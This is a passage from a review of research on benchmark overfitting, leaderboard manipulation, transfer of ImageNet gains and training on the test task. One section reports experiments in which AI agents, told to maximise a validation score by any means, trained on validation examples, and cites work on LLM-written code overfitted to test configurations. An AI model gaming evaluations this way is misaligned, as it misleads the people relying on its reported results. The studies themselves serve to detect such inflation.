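In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) test a third explanation, that successful methods are simple to describe. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores and still settle on a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network and a training schedule. The number of possible short lists is limited, so a method that fits on one can't contain much information about individual test items.

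To test this, they used AI agents, which, unlike human researchers, can start again with no memory of earlier work. One agent spent up to several hundred rounds improving a model, seeing only the model's score on a validation set (examples kept aside for comparing models). A second agent summarised the method in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A third received only this summary and the training data, and tried to build an equally good model.

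The third agent matched the first to within 5% at 38 of the 41 points where the first had set a new record. One recipe for training a small language model differed from the default settings in about 30 ways, but it worked just as well when described in 16 tokens. Performance fell sharply at eight tokens. If the summary can use 100,000 different tokens, the formula gives a margin of about 14 points for the third agent's model on 10,000 items, however many rounds the first agent took. Bertran and colleagues consider this kind of bound loose, and scores on the validation set were in fact close to those on unseen data throughout.

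They also caused overfitting on purpose by letting agents see the validation examples and telling them to maximise the score by any means. In several tasks, they made memorisation easier by shrinking the validation set or adding wrong labels. At 38 of 102 points, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data, often because the agent had trained on the validation examples. Summaries of up to 128 tokens failed to reproduce any of these 38 results, but they also failed to reproduce six of the other 64, so a failure to reproduce is a useful warning sign but not proof of overfitting.

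### Thousands of trials and detailed feedback

Agents can run many more experiments than people can, but more trials alone do not make overfitting likely. In a second experiment, Bertran and colleagues told the agents only whether each model had beaten the previous best. On all eight datasets, these agents did as well as or slightly better than agents that saw full scores. Each run allowed at most 50 trials and seven improvements. With 10,000 test items, the paper's general formula gives a margin of 3.3 points for the seventh improvement. Allowing 5,000 trials with the same seven improvements would raise the margin to only 5.0 points.

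That calculation relies on very limited feedback, and the longest searches in the study ran to several hundred rounds. It is still unknown whether ordinary agents would overfit as little over thousands of trials with full scores.

Repeated testing is more worrying when a benchmark gives detailed feedback. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies benchmarks that report several criteria, such as scores on different tasks. The Ladder works because few submissions set a new record. But if users can weight the tasks as they like, a model that is unremarkable overall may still be the best under some weighting, so many more submissions reveal new information.

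Allouah and Duchi prove that for any fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only like log k, where k is the number of submissions. If the number of criteria also grows in proportion to log k, even the best possible leaderboard needs a test set that grows like √k. Going from a thousand submissions to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32.

They then attacked four real language model benchmarks with a more elaborate version of the coin-tossing strategy. They created thousands of random rules for choosing which of two existing models should answer each question. After submitting all the rules, they used a majority vote to combine the ones that got favourable feedback. They tried this on two types of leaderboard. One revealed a score only when it was a new overall record. The other revealed a submission's scores on every task unless an earlier submission was at least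 as good on all tasks and better on one. The table shows how often the final entry was a false winner, meaning that it ranked first on the reused questions but not on unseen ones.

| Benchmark | Submissions | False winners with overall records only | False winners with scores by task |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 32,768 | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 2,048 | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 32,768 | 1% | 99% |
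| Open LLM Leaderboard | 32,768 | 61% | 100% |

The final entry never ranked first on the unseen questions. Even the more restrictive leaderboard was easy to manipulate on three of the four benchmarks, because it revealed every new record, however small. On HELM Capabilities, requiring an improvement of more than half a point cut the share of false winners to 8% when the leaderboard showed overall records, but only to 67% when it showed scores by task.

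These figures come from a deliberate attack, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has the same problem. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) gives some reason for concern. It studies automated searches in which a language model writes and revises programs, and describes code that is overfitted to the test configurations.

*RoboPhD* (2026) explains that two systems for improving AI agents, GEPA and Autoresearch, show the agent only an average validation score, to avoid overfitting. Those evaluations help to rank candidates but don't show how to improve them. With a budget of 1,500 evaluations, GEPA could try about seven candidates when it used 200 validation examples, and about 13 when it used 100. The smaller validation sets led to better final test scores in all eight comparisons, despite the greater risk of overfitting.

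### Publishing only the best result

A developer can also inflate a score without learning anything from the feedback, by testing several versions of a model in private and publishing only the highest score. This inflation is usually modest because it grows at the slower of the two rates. But it favours developers who test more versions, so it can change a ranking.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. The researchers, several of whom worked for the AI company Cohere, found that Meta tested 27 private model variants shortly before it released Llama 4, and that Google tested ten over three months. They found no private variants from academic laboratories.

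To see how much luck could matter, they submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, pointing out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap. They do overlap, but a developer who publishes the higher of two chance results still gains on average. The margins were about 21 points either way. If they were typical, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high.

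More votes reduce the effect. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points from 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. It rejects the paper's original figure of 100 points or more because that figure depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants' scores would differ. Singh and colleagues later simulated 20 variants and estimated a gain of about 50 points.

The two simulations partly measure different things. LMArena simulated identical models, so its 11 points come entirely from luck, while the variants in Singh and colleagues' simulation differ in quality. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, argues that finding the variant with the highest true score is part of what a benchmark is for. This is reasonable if the target is the preferences of Arena's voters. For any other target, the variant voters like best may not be the best one, and collecting more votes won't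 correct that.

They also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an undisclosed privilege of a few companies. LMArena replies that it published its policy in March 2024, that any developer may submit variants, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers may still test several variants in private, but Arena labels the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release. These new votes work like a fresh test set and gradually remove the luck from the published score.

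A leaderboard with fixed questions receives no new votes, and outsiders usually don't know how many variants a developer tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore calculate how many hidden variants a developer could have tried before its lead stopped being convincing. That number depends on how similar the variants are. In their scenarios, trying 27 related variants increases the lead needed to be convincing as much as trying 5 to 19 independent ones would.

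They applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, comparing each model with a nearby one from another developer. Of 394 such leads, 391 were too small to be statistically significant even if nobody had tested hidden variants. The top model's lead was one of the other three. If the scores of its hidden variants had a correlation of at least 0.56, its lead would still be significant with up to 17 variants, or up to eight under a stricter calculation, but not with 27, the number Meta tested on Chatbot Arena.

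## Testing whether gains carry over to different datasets

A model that outperforms another on new questions from the same source may not do so on a different kind of data. To test this, researchers first have to decide how much of each model to reuse on the new dataset. They have four main options for image-recognition networks.

| What they reuse | What they train on the new dataset | What they are comparing |
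|---|---|---|
| The whole trained network | Nothing | Finished models |
| Its features (the numbers it computes from a picture just before choosing a category) | A simple classifier that reads the features | What the networks have learned |
| Its weights, as a starting point (fine-tuning) | The whole network | Designs and what they have learned, together |
| Its design only | The whole network, from scratch | Designs |

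*Accuracy on the Line* mostly took the first option, which works only if both datasets have the same categories. Tests on more distant datasets need one of the other options, and which one is used can reverse the result. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) compared the large network ResNet-152 with the much smaller MobileNet v1. ResNet-152 is more accurate on ImageNet, by 79.3% to 72.4%. It was also more accurate after fine-tuning on Caltech-101, a set of object photographs with only 3,060 training images, by 93.2% to 90.1%. But when both networks were trained on Caltech-101 from scratch, MobileNet was more accurate, by 73.0% to 64.9%.

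### Twelve datasets of web pictures

Kornblith and colleagues compared 16 networks on 12 datasets, including pictures of food, birds, cars, aircraft and textures. The networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 80.8%. The team retrained every network on ImageNet with the same settings, then correlated ImageNet accuracy with average performance on the 12 datasets. The correlation was 0.99 when they reused the features, 0.96 after fine-tuning and 0.55 when they trained from scratch.

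The last figure combines two different results. The correlation was 0.86 on the five datasets with more than 10,000 training images, but only 0.29 on the seven smaller ones. One possible reason is that ImageNet accuracy depends on both how much a network can learn and how well its built-in assumptions suit images, and those assumptions may matter more when there is little training data.

The average over 12 datasets also hides that ImageNet rank was a poor guide to results on some of them, even in the study with the strongest correlations. For fine-tuned networks, the published scores give a correlation with ImageNet scores of about 0.94 for CIFAR-10 but only about 0.5 for Stanford Cars, where models must tell apart 196 kinds of car, and for a similar dataset of aircraft. NASNet-A Large, the best of the 16 networks on ImageNet, came 12th on Stanford Cars.

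The correlation of 0.99 also depended on training all the networks in the same way. When the team used the features of networks that other researchers had already trained and published, it was only 0.37, which could be due to chance. They traced the problem to four choices in the training recipe:

- *label smoothing*, which teaches the network to be slightly less than certain of every label
- *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network during training
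- an extra classifier attached partway through the network
- leaving out an adjustable scale in the layers that keep the network's internal numbers in a steady range

These training settings changed ImageNet accuracy by only about a point, and several raised it, but they made the features much worse for other datasets. The difference in average accuracy on those datasets between the usual settings and the best ones was about as large as that between the worst and best networks in the study. After fine-tuning, the settings mattered much less.

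Gains on ImageNet from better designs therefore carried over almost perfectly to other datasets, while similar-looking gains from the training recipe could make results on those datasets worse. Someone who sees a one-point improvement on ImageNet and plans to reuse the features needs to know whether the improvement came from the design or the training recipe.

### A dataset chosen to differ from ImageNet

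Salaudeen and Hardt built *ImageNot* to find out whether researchers would have picked the same network designs if they had competed on a very different dataset. It has 1,000 categories with 1,000 training pictures each, about the same scale as ImageNet. The categories are unrelated nouns that do not appear in ImageNet. The pictures come from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned images from the web. A language model picked the pictures whose captions best matched the dictionary definition of each noun. Nobody checked the labels by hand, so many of them are wrong. A network trained to tell the two datasets apart was right 97% of the time.

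Salaudeen and Hardt then took nine well-known designs, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022), and trained them from scratch on ImageNot. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. From AlexNet to the best design, accuracy rose from 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot, a factor of about 1.5 on both. Each design's accuracy relative to AlexNet's was nearly the same on the two datasets, with a slope of 1.01 and a correlation of 0.99. The gain in percentage points was smaller on ImageNot, at about 20 points compared with 28 on ImageNet.

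This is strong evidence that ImageNet's particular categories and clean labels were not needed to identify the better designs. Two unrelated rankings of nine designs would match exactly only once in 362,880 times. The rankings matched even though some of the designs, such as ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161, have very similar ImageNet accuracy. But the sample is small, and Salaudeen and Hardt chose the designs partly because popular software libraries include them. Designs that worked only on ImageNet may have been less likely to become popular, so the sample may favour designs whose advantages carry over.

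The result also depends on how the researchers tuned each network. Since they knew how the networks ranked on ImageNet, they could have kept adjusting a network until its new rank matched. To prevent this, they started from the settings published for ImageNet, gave every network the same number of tuning runs, and widened the range of settings only if some network failed to train. These rules limit bias but do not guarantee that each network did as well as it could, whereas the ImageNet scores came from ready-made models that had benefited from years of tuning.

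Networks with similar scores remain hard to rank. The researchers trained each design three times on CIFAR-10, and the error bars of most of the top designs overlapped. When they blurred, cropped or otherwise altered the test images, ConvNeXt overtook EfficientNet V2, the usual leader, on both ImageNet and ImageNot.

Features trained on ImageNot worked less well on CIFAR-10 than features trained on ImageNet, even though the designs ranked in the same order on both datasets. So a dataset that is good for comparing designs isn't necessarily good for training features to reuse.

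### Six practical datasets

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, noticed that all 12 datasets in the earlier study came from the web, often through keyword searches. They chose six datasets that experts had assembled for a practical purpose, four of them from Kaggle competitions. They fine-tuned 19 networks with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, and searched for good training settings for each network on each dataset.

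Over the full range of ImageNet accuracy, networks that scored higher on ImageNet also did better on all six datasets. The table covers only networks above 70% on ImageNet. Each slope is the change in a dataset's score, in points, for each one-point increase in ImageNet accuracy, with every metric on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Dataset | Task | Slope | Correlation | What happened to gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
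| Human Protein Atlas | Identify proteins in microscope images | 0.29 | 0.26 | Continued |
| Caltech Camera Traps | Identify animals in automatic photographs | 0.11 | 0.17 | Continued, but slowly |
| SIIM-ISIC Melanoma | Detect skin cancer | 0.05 | 0.44 | Nearly levelled off |
| Cassava Leaf Disease | Diagnose diseases of a crop plant | 0.02 | 0.12 | Levelled off |
| APTOS 2019 Blindness | Grade diabetic eye disease | 0.01 | 0.06 | Levelled off |
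| EuroSAT | Classify land use in satellite pictures | 0.00 | 0.05 | Levelled off near the maximum |

A network that scores ten points higher on ImageNet would be expected to score about three points higher on the protein images but only 0.2 points higher on the cassava leaves. The correlations are all weak, and they are imprecise because they come from so few networks.

Gains can level off because a dataset has become too easy. On EuroSAT, every network above 60% on ImageNet scored more than 98.5%, leaving little room to improve. To see whether this explained why gains leveled off on the other datasets, Fang and colleagues looked at what Kaggle competitors had achieved by other means. The winner of the eye disease competition used extra training data, more varied training pictures and a combination of several models, and scored 0.936 on a measure of agreement with doctors' grades, where 1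 is perfect.

When Fang and colleagues added some of these improvements to their own networks, scores rose by at least 0.03. With the improvements added, ResNet-50 and Inception-ResNet v2 both scored 0.896, even though Inception-ResNet v2 is clearly better on ImageNet. The larger ResNet-152 scored 0.890. Scores on this task could still improve, but using designs that do better on ImageNet didn't raise them.

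The cassava competition shows the same pattern. Its winner reported that EfficientNet B4, MobileNet and a vision transformer scored 89.5%, 89.4% and 88.8% on their own, but 91.3% when combined.

For melanoma, whether gains carry over depends on the metric. The competition scored models by how well they ranked malignant pictures above benign ones, and gains on this measure were tiny. When Fang and colleagues used plain accuracy instead, the models' order matched their ImageNet order more closely. But only 8.8% of the pictures showed melanoma, so a model that called every picture benign would score over 90% on accuracy while finding no cancer.

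Gains from training tricks again did not reliably carry over. AugMix, which distorts the training pictures, raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 77.5%, but its accuracy on the camera trap pictures fell from 72.0% to 71.6%. RandAugment, a similar method, improved both, to 78.8% and 72.9%.

### Chest X-rays and wildlife

*CheXtransfer* (Ke, Ellsworth and colleagues, 2021), the chest X-ray study that Liao and colleagues cite, is the clearest case of no relation between ImageNet accuracy and performance on another dataset. It trained 16 networks on CheXpert's 224,316 X-rays. The rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and CheXpert performance was 0.06 for networks first trained on ImageNet and 0.08 for networks trained from scratch.

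The result after ImageNet training is the less informative of the two. All 16 networks scored between 0.853 and 0.866, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That range is about as wide as the margin of error on one network's score, so chance may explain much of the ranking, and no benchmark could have predicted it well.

The networks trained from scratch differed more, with scores from 0.814 to 0.866, and the gap between best and worst was far larger than chance would explain. Larger networks tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.79 between score and number of adjustable weights. ImageNet accuracy did not predict the scores (correlation of 0.08), but with only 16 networks the 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.55, so a moderate relation can't be ruled out.

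Ke and colleagues found that networks designed partly by automated search, such as EfficientNet and MobileNet, did worse on X-rays than older designs. They suggest that the search overfitted to ImageNet. They also note that X-rays, unlike ordinary photographs, are grey, all show the same part of the body, and may show signs of disease in only a few pixels. However, they tested none of these explanations, and they trained every network for the same short time with the same learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training), so the newer designs may have needed different settings.

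*BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) tested 46 newer networks on nine ecology image tasks, such as identifying plankton under a microscope and recognising individual beluga whales. The rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and performance on these tasks was 0.55 overall and 0.42 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.65) for networks above 75% on ImageNet.

Stevens concludes that ranking networks by ImageNet accuracy puts about 22% of pairs in the wrong order for the ecology tasks, and 30% of pairs among the stronger networks. Stevens calculates these shares as (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is Spearman's rho. That formula is correct only for Kendall's tau, which is usually smaller than rho, so the true shares are probably nearer 31% and 36%. Still, among the leading networks from 11 model families, SigLIP 2 had both the highest ImageNet accuracy and the highest average on the ecology tasks.

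Stevens attributes the weak correlation to the differences between scientific pictures and web photographs. However, the study reused the features of published networks, whose developers had used different training recipes and data. Kornblith and colleagues got a rank correlation of 0.48 when they reused published networks' features on ordinary web pictures, so the ecology tasks may not be the cause. Training data mattered for some networks. BioCLIP 2, which learned from pictures of organisms, scored 80.0% on ImageNet and averaged 41.7 on the ecology tasks, while the general-purpose AIMv2 scored 86.7% and averaged 36.9.

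### Question answering, real and artificial

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) ran the closest equivalent for language in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* They trained 20 methods published between 2016 and 2020 separately on each of 32 benchmarks, in which the model must find the words in a passage that answer a question. As in ImageNot, they compared methods rather than finished models. The table shows how well the ranking of methods on some of these benchmarks agreed with the ranking on SQuAD.

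| Benchmark | What is different from SQuAD | Kendall's tau with SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| QAMR | Shorter passages and questions | 0.94 |
| HotpotQA | Questions require combining several facts | 0.92 |
| NewsQA | News articles; the writers saw only summaries | 0.87 |
| NaturalQuestions | Real search queries | 0.84 |
| DROP | Questions require working with numbers | 0.77 |
| SQuAD with 20,000 training questions | Less than a quarter of the training data | 0.94 |
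| SQuAD with 1,000 training questions | About 1% of the training data | 0.77 |
| Children's Book Test (names) | Sentences with a missing name | 0.88 |
| LAMBADA | Passages with a missing last word | 0.85 |
| ReCoRD | News summaries with a missing name | 0.79 |

These figures are high, but much of the agreement comes from one big advance. Ten of the twenty methods use *pretraining*, in which the model first learns from a large amount of ordinary text, and all ten beat the other ten on SQuAD. Of the 190 pairs of methods, 100 have one from each group. If another benchmark ranked all the pretrained methods above the rest but ordered the methods within each group at random, its tau with SQuAD would still average 0.53. Liu and colleagues therefore also looked at each group separately, and agreement between the benchmarks written by people was high in both.

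Individual reversals can still be large. The smaller version of BERT, an early pretrained model, beat the older FusionNet by 81.5% to 72.9% on SQuAD but lost by 52.6% to 57.8% on DROP. DROP's numerical questions or unsuitable training settings could explain the reversal. Liu and colleagues ran 3,840 experiments but could try only six training settings for each method on each benchmark, including the one used for SQuAD.

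Some disagreements had identifiable causes. To be difficult, ReCoRD leaves out every question that one strong older model answered correctly. Methods weaker than that model did badly on the remaining questions, so they could not be ranked properly on ReCoRD, but the stronger methods ranked much as they did on SQuAD.

Another benchmark, made from CNN news stories, replaces names with codes. The software for the DocumentReader method treated all these codes as the same unknown word. Treating unknown words alike had done little harm on SQuAD, but it made the possible answers on the CNN stories indistinguishable. Even after Liu and colleagues fixed this, DocumentReader's gains on SQuAD did not carry over to the CNN benchmark.

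The rankings did not carry over to bAbI, a set of small artificial tasks about people moving between rooms and picking up objects. With 900 training questions per task, most methods either scored nearly 100% or did little better than guessing, so there were few differences to rank them by.

Liu and colleagues then built two artificial benchmarks to find out what agreement with SQuAD requires. In the first, the passages are random words. Each question consists of the words around the answer, with some shuffled, dropped or replaced by related words, so a model can succeed by matching similar words. The older methods still ranked much as they did on SQuAD, but pretraining gave no advantage, so the overall rankings disagreed. They also disagreed when the passages came from Wikipedia, which suggests that the disagreement came from the skill being tested rather than the random text.

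The second benchmark strings together facts from the database Wikidata, such as "Mae Jemison birthplace Decatur", and refers to the same person or place by different names. Some questions require background knowledge, for instance that NASA is a space agency. The text isn't natural language either, but the benchmark ranked both pretrained and older methods much as SQuAD did. When the team removed the alternative names, every method got a nearly perfect score, so the benchmark could no longer rank them.

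A new benchmark can therefore rank models in the same order as the old one, even if it looks nothing like it, if it requires the skills that separated the models before and is neither too easy nor too hard for them. This is the best-tested explanation in these studies, because Liu and colleagues changed the benchmarks and measured the effect. Their experiment covered one type of question answering, and researchers haven't run an equivalent one on pictures.

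### Explanations for the failures on images

Fang and colleagues checked several simpler explanations for why ImageNet gains carried over to the web datasets but levelled off on most of the practical ones. Having few categories cannot alone explain the failures. The practical datasets have two to 28 categories, but CIFAR-10 has ten, and the team found a strong correlation with ImageNet when they repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with their own methods. Training sets were also similar in size in the two studies. Larger networks did not consistently do better on the practical datasets, although they did on chest X-rays without ImageNet training.

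The amount of training data seems to matter when networks learn from scratch. Kornblith and colleagues found significantly stronger correlations on larger datasets when they trained this way, but not when they reused features or fine-tuned. Their datasets also differed in subject and difficulty, so this is weaker evidence than Liu and colleagues got by shrinking a single dataset, SQuAD. Having more data doesn't guarantee that gains carry over, since they didn't on CheXpert, which is much larger than any of the 12 web datasets.

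Fang and colleagues' explanation is that the web datasets resemble each other because they come from similar sources. By a standard measure of visual difference, the practical datasets are further from ImageNet than the web datasets are. ImageNot fits this explanation, since its pictures also come from the web. But within the practical group, visual similarity predicts gains poorly. Gains levelled off on the cassava leaf images, which are ordinary colour photographs, and were largest on the microscope images of proteins, which look nothing like ImageNet.

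The idea remains a conjecture because web and practical datasets differ in many ways. A direct test would collect pictures of the same categories from both the web and practical use, and compare how well ImageNet predicts the ranking of models on each.

Results on other practical datasets can help someone choose a network for a new practical task. For five of the six practical datasets, average performance on the other five gave information about a network's score that its ImageNet accuracy did not. The exception was EuroSAT, where scores were close to the maximum. Fang and colleagues therefore suggest using average accuracy across practical datasets as a benchmark for future methods.

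## Allowing for models that were trained for the test

Liu and colleagues trained 20 question-answering methods on the same questions before comparing them. But developers of the language models on leaderboards each train on different text, often without disclosing it, so a weaker model can score higher just because it was trained more on that kind of question.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) uses the term *training on the test task* for any use of knowledge about a benchmark's tasks during training. The developers of Qwen, for example, mixed instructions and sample answers into the text their models first learned from. The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their text to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the mixtures of text for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by comparing benchmark scores. *Language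 Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses an even more direct method, which trains a classifier to recognise documents that resemble benchmark questions and by default keeps only the top-scoring 10% of the text.

This differs from contamination because the model doesn't have to see any test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider it cheating, since a model that has practised multiple-choice questions really is better at answering them. But the advantage may not carry over to a target with a different kind of question. In the earlier notation, such practice adds more to b for some models than for others. A fresh test set such as GSM1k may not reveal the advantage, because practice also helps with new questions of the same kind.

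### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose fine-tuning all language models on the same practice material before comparing them. This is similar to how the organisers of the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, handled altitude training. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, and the organisers let everyone train that way instead of banning it.

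They tested this on 56 *base models*, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training to follow instructions. They compared models from before and after November 2023, around the time when developers' technical reports began to mention practices of this kind. Newer models often use more computing power, so the researchers fitted a formula that allows for it:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

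Here A is a model's accuracy, C is the computing power used to train it, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. Models do no better than guessing until log C reaches the threshold c, and then improve at a rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal computing power. θ was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8k.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks and tested it on MMLU again. They did the same for GSM8k with about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones much less, so the newer models' advantage disappeared. In a related calculation, the remaining advantage was −0.4 points on MMLU and 0.0 on GSM8k, with standard errors of 0.9 and 3.2 points. A real advantage of more than about two points on MMLU is therefore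 unlikely, but one of up to six points on GSM8k is still possible.

The result concerns only models trained with equal computing power, so newer models may still be better than older ones. It also leaves out the cost of running the models. Llama 3 8B took about as much computing power to train as Llama 2 70B and performs about as well, but it is much smaller and therefore cheaper to run.

The researchers also deliberately reproduced the newer models' advantage by fine-tuning copies of the older models. The copies led the originals by slightly more than newer models had led older ones. Training both groups further for the test removed the lead.

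Comparing question formats helps to rule out contamination as the main cause of the newer models' advantage. MMLU lists four lettered answers and asks for a letter. For ARC, a set of school-level questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, evaluators usually don't list the options but check which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage on ARC or HellaSwag when scored this way, but they had a large one once the researchers rewrote the questions with lettered options. Their advantage on MMLU disappeared when the researchers scored it without listing the options. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so practice with lettered questions is the better explanation.

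Giving the models equal practice also changed their rankings. Models moved by an average of 4.8 places on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8k, and one moved 21 places. The Qwen 1.5 models had seemed to make better use of computing power than the Llama 2 and Pythia families, but after the adjustment all three followed about the same trend.

The adjustment worked less well on some harder benchmarks. The newer models' advantage shrank by only 19% on MMLU-Pro and 33% on the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems, and it remained statistically significant on both. One possible reason is that MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the remaining advantage fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. But most of that advantage was still there, so part of it may be a real improvement.

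### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Training on the test task also affects claims about *emergence*, where small models show no sign of an ability and larger ones suddenly have it. On MMLU, the older models did little better than guessing until their training used about 10²² arithmetic operations, roughly the amount used to train Pythia 6.9B. After Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned them on 64,000 practice questions, the threshold fell to about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, close to the amount used to train the much smaller Pythia 410M.

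The improvement also became more predictable after the practice. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of computing power explained 95% of the variation in MMLU scores, up from 63%. The jump on MMLU remained even with the Brier score, which takes account of the probability a model gives to each answer, although other researchers had suggested that emergence is mostly an effect of all-or-nothing scoring. The rise was smoother when the questions were scored without lettered options, so much of the apparent jump in knowledge was probably a jump in the ability to handle multiple-choice questions.

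### Train-before-test

Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, now with Guanhua Zhang, then asked whether equal practice would also make different benchmarks agree on which models are better. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, they applied the following procedure to 61 models and 24 benchmarks:

1. Take a benchmark that comes with at least 1,000 training examples, and set some examples aside for validation.
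2. Fine-tune each model on up to 50,000 of the training examples, going through them five times. Repeat this at three learning rates.
3. Keep the version of each model that does best on the validation examples.
4. Score these versions on the test set and rank the models.
5. Repeat all of this for every benchmark, starting again from the original models, and calculate Kendall's tau for each pair of benchmarks.

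This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of model and benchmark. To save memory, the researchers trained a small set of added weights for each one and left the original weights unchanged.

The average tau rose from 0.52 for the models as released to 0.76 after fine-tuning. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks ranked about 12% of model pairs in opposite orders on average, down from 24%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

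| Benchmarks compared | Tau for models as released | Tau after equal training |
|---|---|---|
| All 276 pairs (average) | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| All 276 pairs, with differences too small to be significant counted as ties | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Natural Questions Open and each of the other 23 (average) | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Natural Questions Open and ARC-Challenge | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Natural Questions Open and QNLI | 0.00 | 0.76 |
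| The two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8k and MathQA | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Social-IQA and CommonsenseQA | 0.72 | 0.59 |

The original rankings can be very misleading, as they were on Natural Questions Open, which uses real search queries. Qwen1.5-14B, one of the largest models in the study, ranked about 50th on it as released and about 14th after fine-tuning. This is one of only two benchmarks in the study on which models write their own answers, so some capable models may simply not have learned the expected answer format.

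Chance explains little of the original disagreement, because counting close scores as ties raised the average tau only from 0.52 to 0.58. The two pairs of benchmarks that agreed less after training both include Social-IQA, which asks about everyday social situations. One of these pairs, shown in the last row, is made up of two tests of common sense, so equal practice does not guarantee that similar benchmarks will agree.

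The researchers also used principal component analysis, which finds a few combined scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first component accounted for 70% of the variation in scores before the training and 86% after it. Among the Qwen models alone, the figure rose from 74% to 93%.

The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights), which makes a high tau easier to reach. This range can't explain the improvement, since the comparisons before and after used the same models, but the method may be less reliable for ranking two models of similar size.

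### Whether fine-tuning hides real differences

Fine-tuning might make rankings agree by erasing most of the real differences between models other than size. To check whether the shared ranking existed before fine-tuning, *Train-before-Test* measured how well the original models predicted text from 2025, which none of them could have seen in training. It left out the Gemma models because the software measured them unreliably. For base models, the ranking on this measure agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (average tau 0.78). For models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, the average was only 0.51.

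This is good evidence that fine-tuning brings out differences that base models already have. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026) reports a conflicting result for federated training, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their data. Its models differed a lot in how well they predicted text, but these differences mostly disappeared after fine-tuning on the language tasks in GLUE. Rankings based on direct text prediction stayed much closer to the original order. Fine-tuning may hide smaller differences while preserving the large differences between a tiny model and one 200 times its size.

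Train-before-test can also hide differences that matter to users. Suppose one developer has trained a model on many more mathematics problems than its rivals used. If all the models then get the same mathematics training, that model may lose its lead, but someone who uses it as released still benefits from the extra training. Train-before-test therefore measures what the researchers call *model potential*, or how well a model can do after further training. They recommend it for choosing a model to adapt, and direct testing for judging whether a model is ready to use.

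A model's scores before adaptation can be a poor guide to how well it will perform afterwards. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) found a weak correlation between base models' accuracy on common knowledge benchmarks and their HealthBench results after instruction training. HealthBench tests open-ended answers about health.

*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a small experiment. Four base models kept the same order on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified after training on the same 70,000 examples. However, predicting later scores from earlier ones on the same benchmark is easier than predicting performance on health advice from performance on knowledge questions. Four models would also keep their order by chance one time in 24.

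### Practising without a training set

Train-before-test needs suitable training examples, which many newer benchmarks don't supply. The choice of substitute can greatly affect a model's score. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, differed by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Because they ran this check on only one model, it doesn't show how much the choice would change a ranking.

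Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and learns from rewards. The model first practises on one question with a known answer to learn the format. It then answers each test question 32 times and earns a reward for each attempt that matches its most common answer to that question. This second stage does not use the correct answers.

With this method, the correlation between model rankings on GSM8k and MathQA rose from 0.58 to 0.91. To check whether training on the test questions caused overfitting, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. The models scored nearly the same on both halves.

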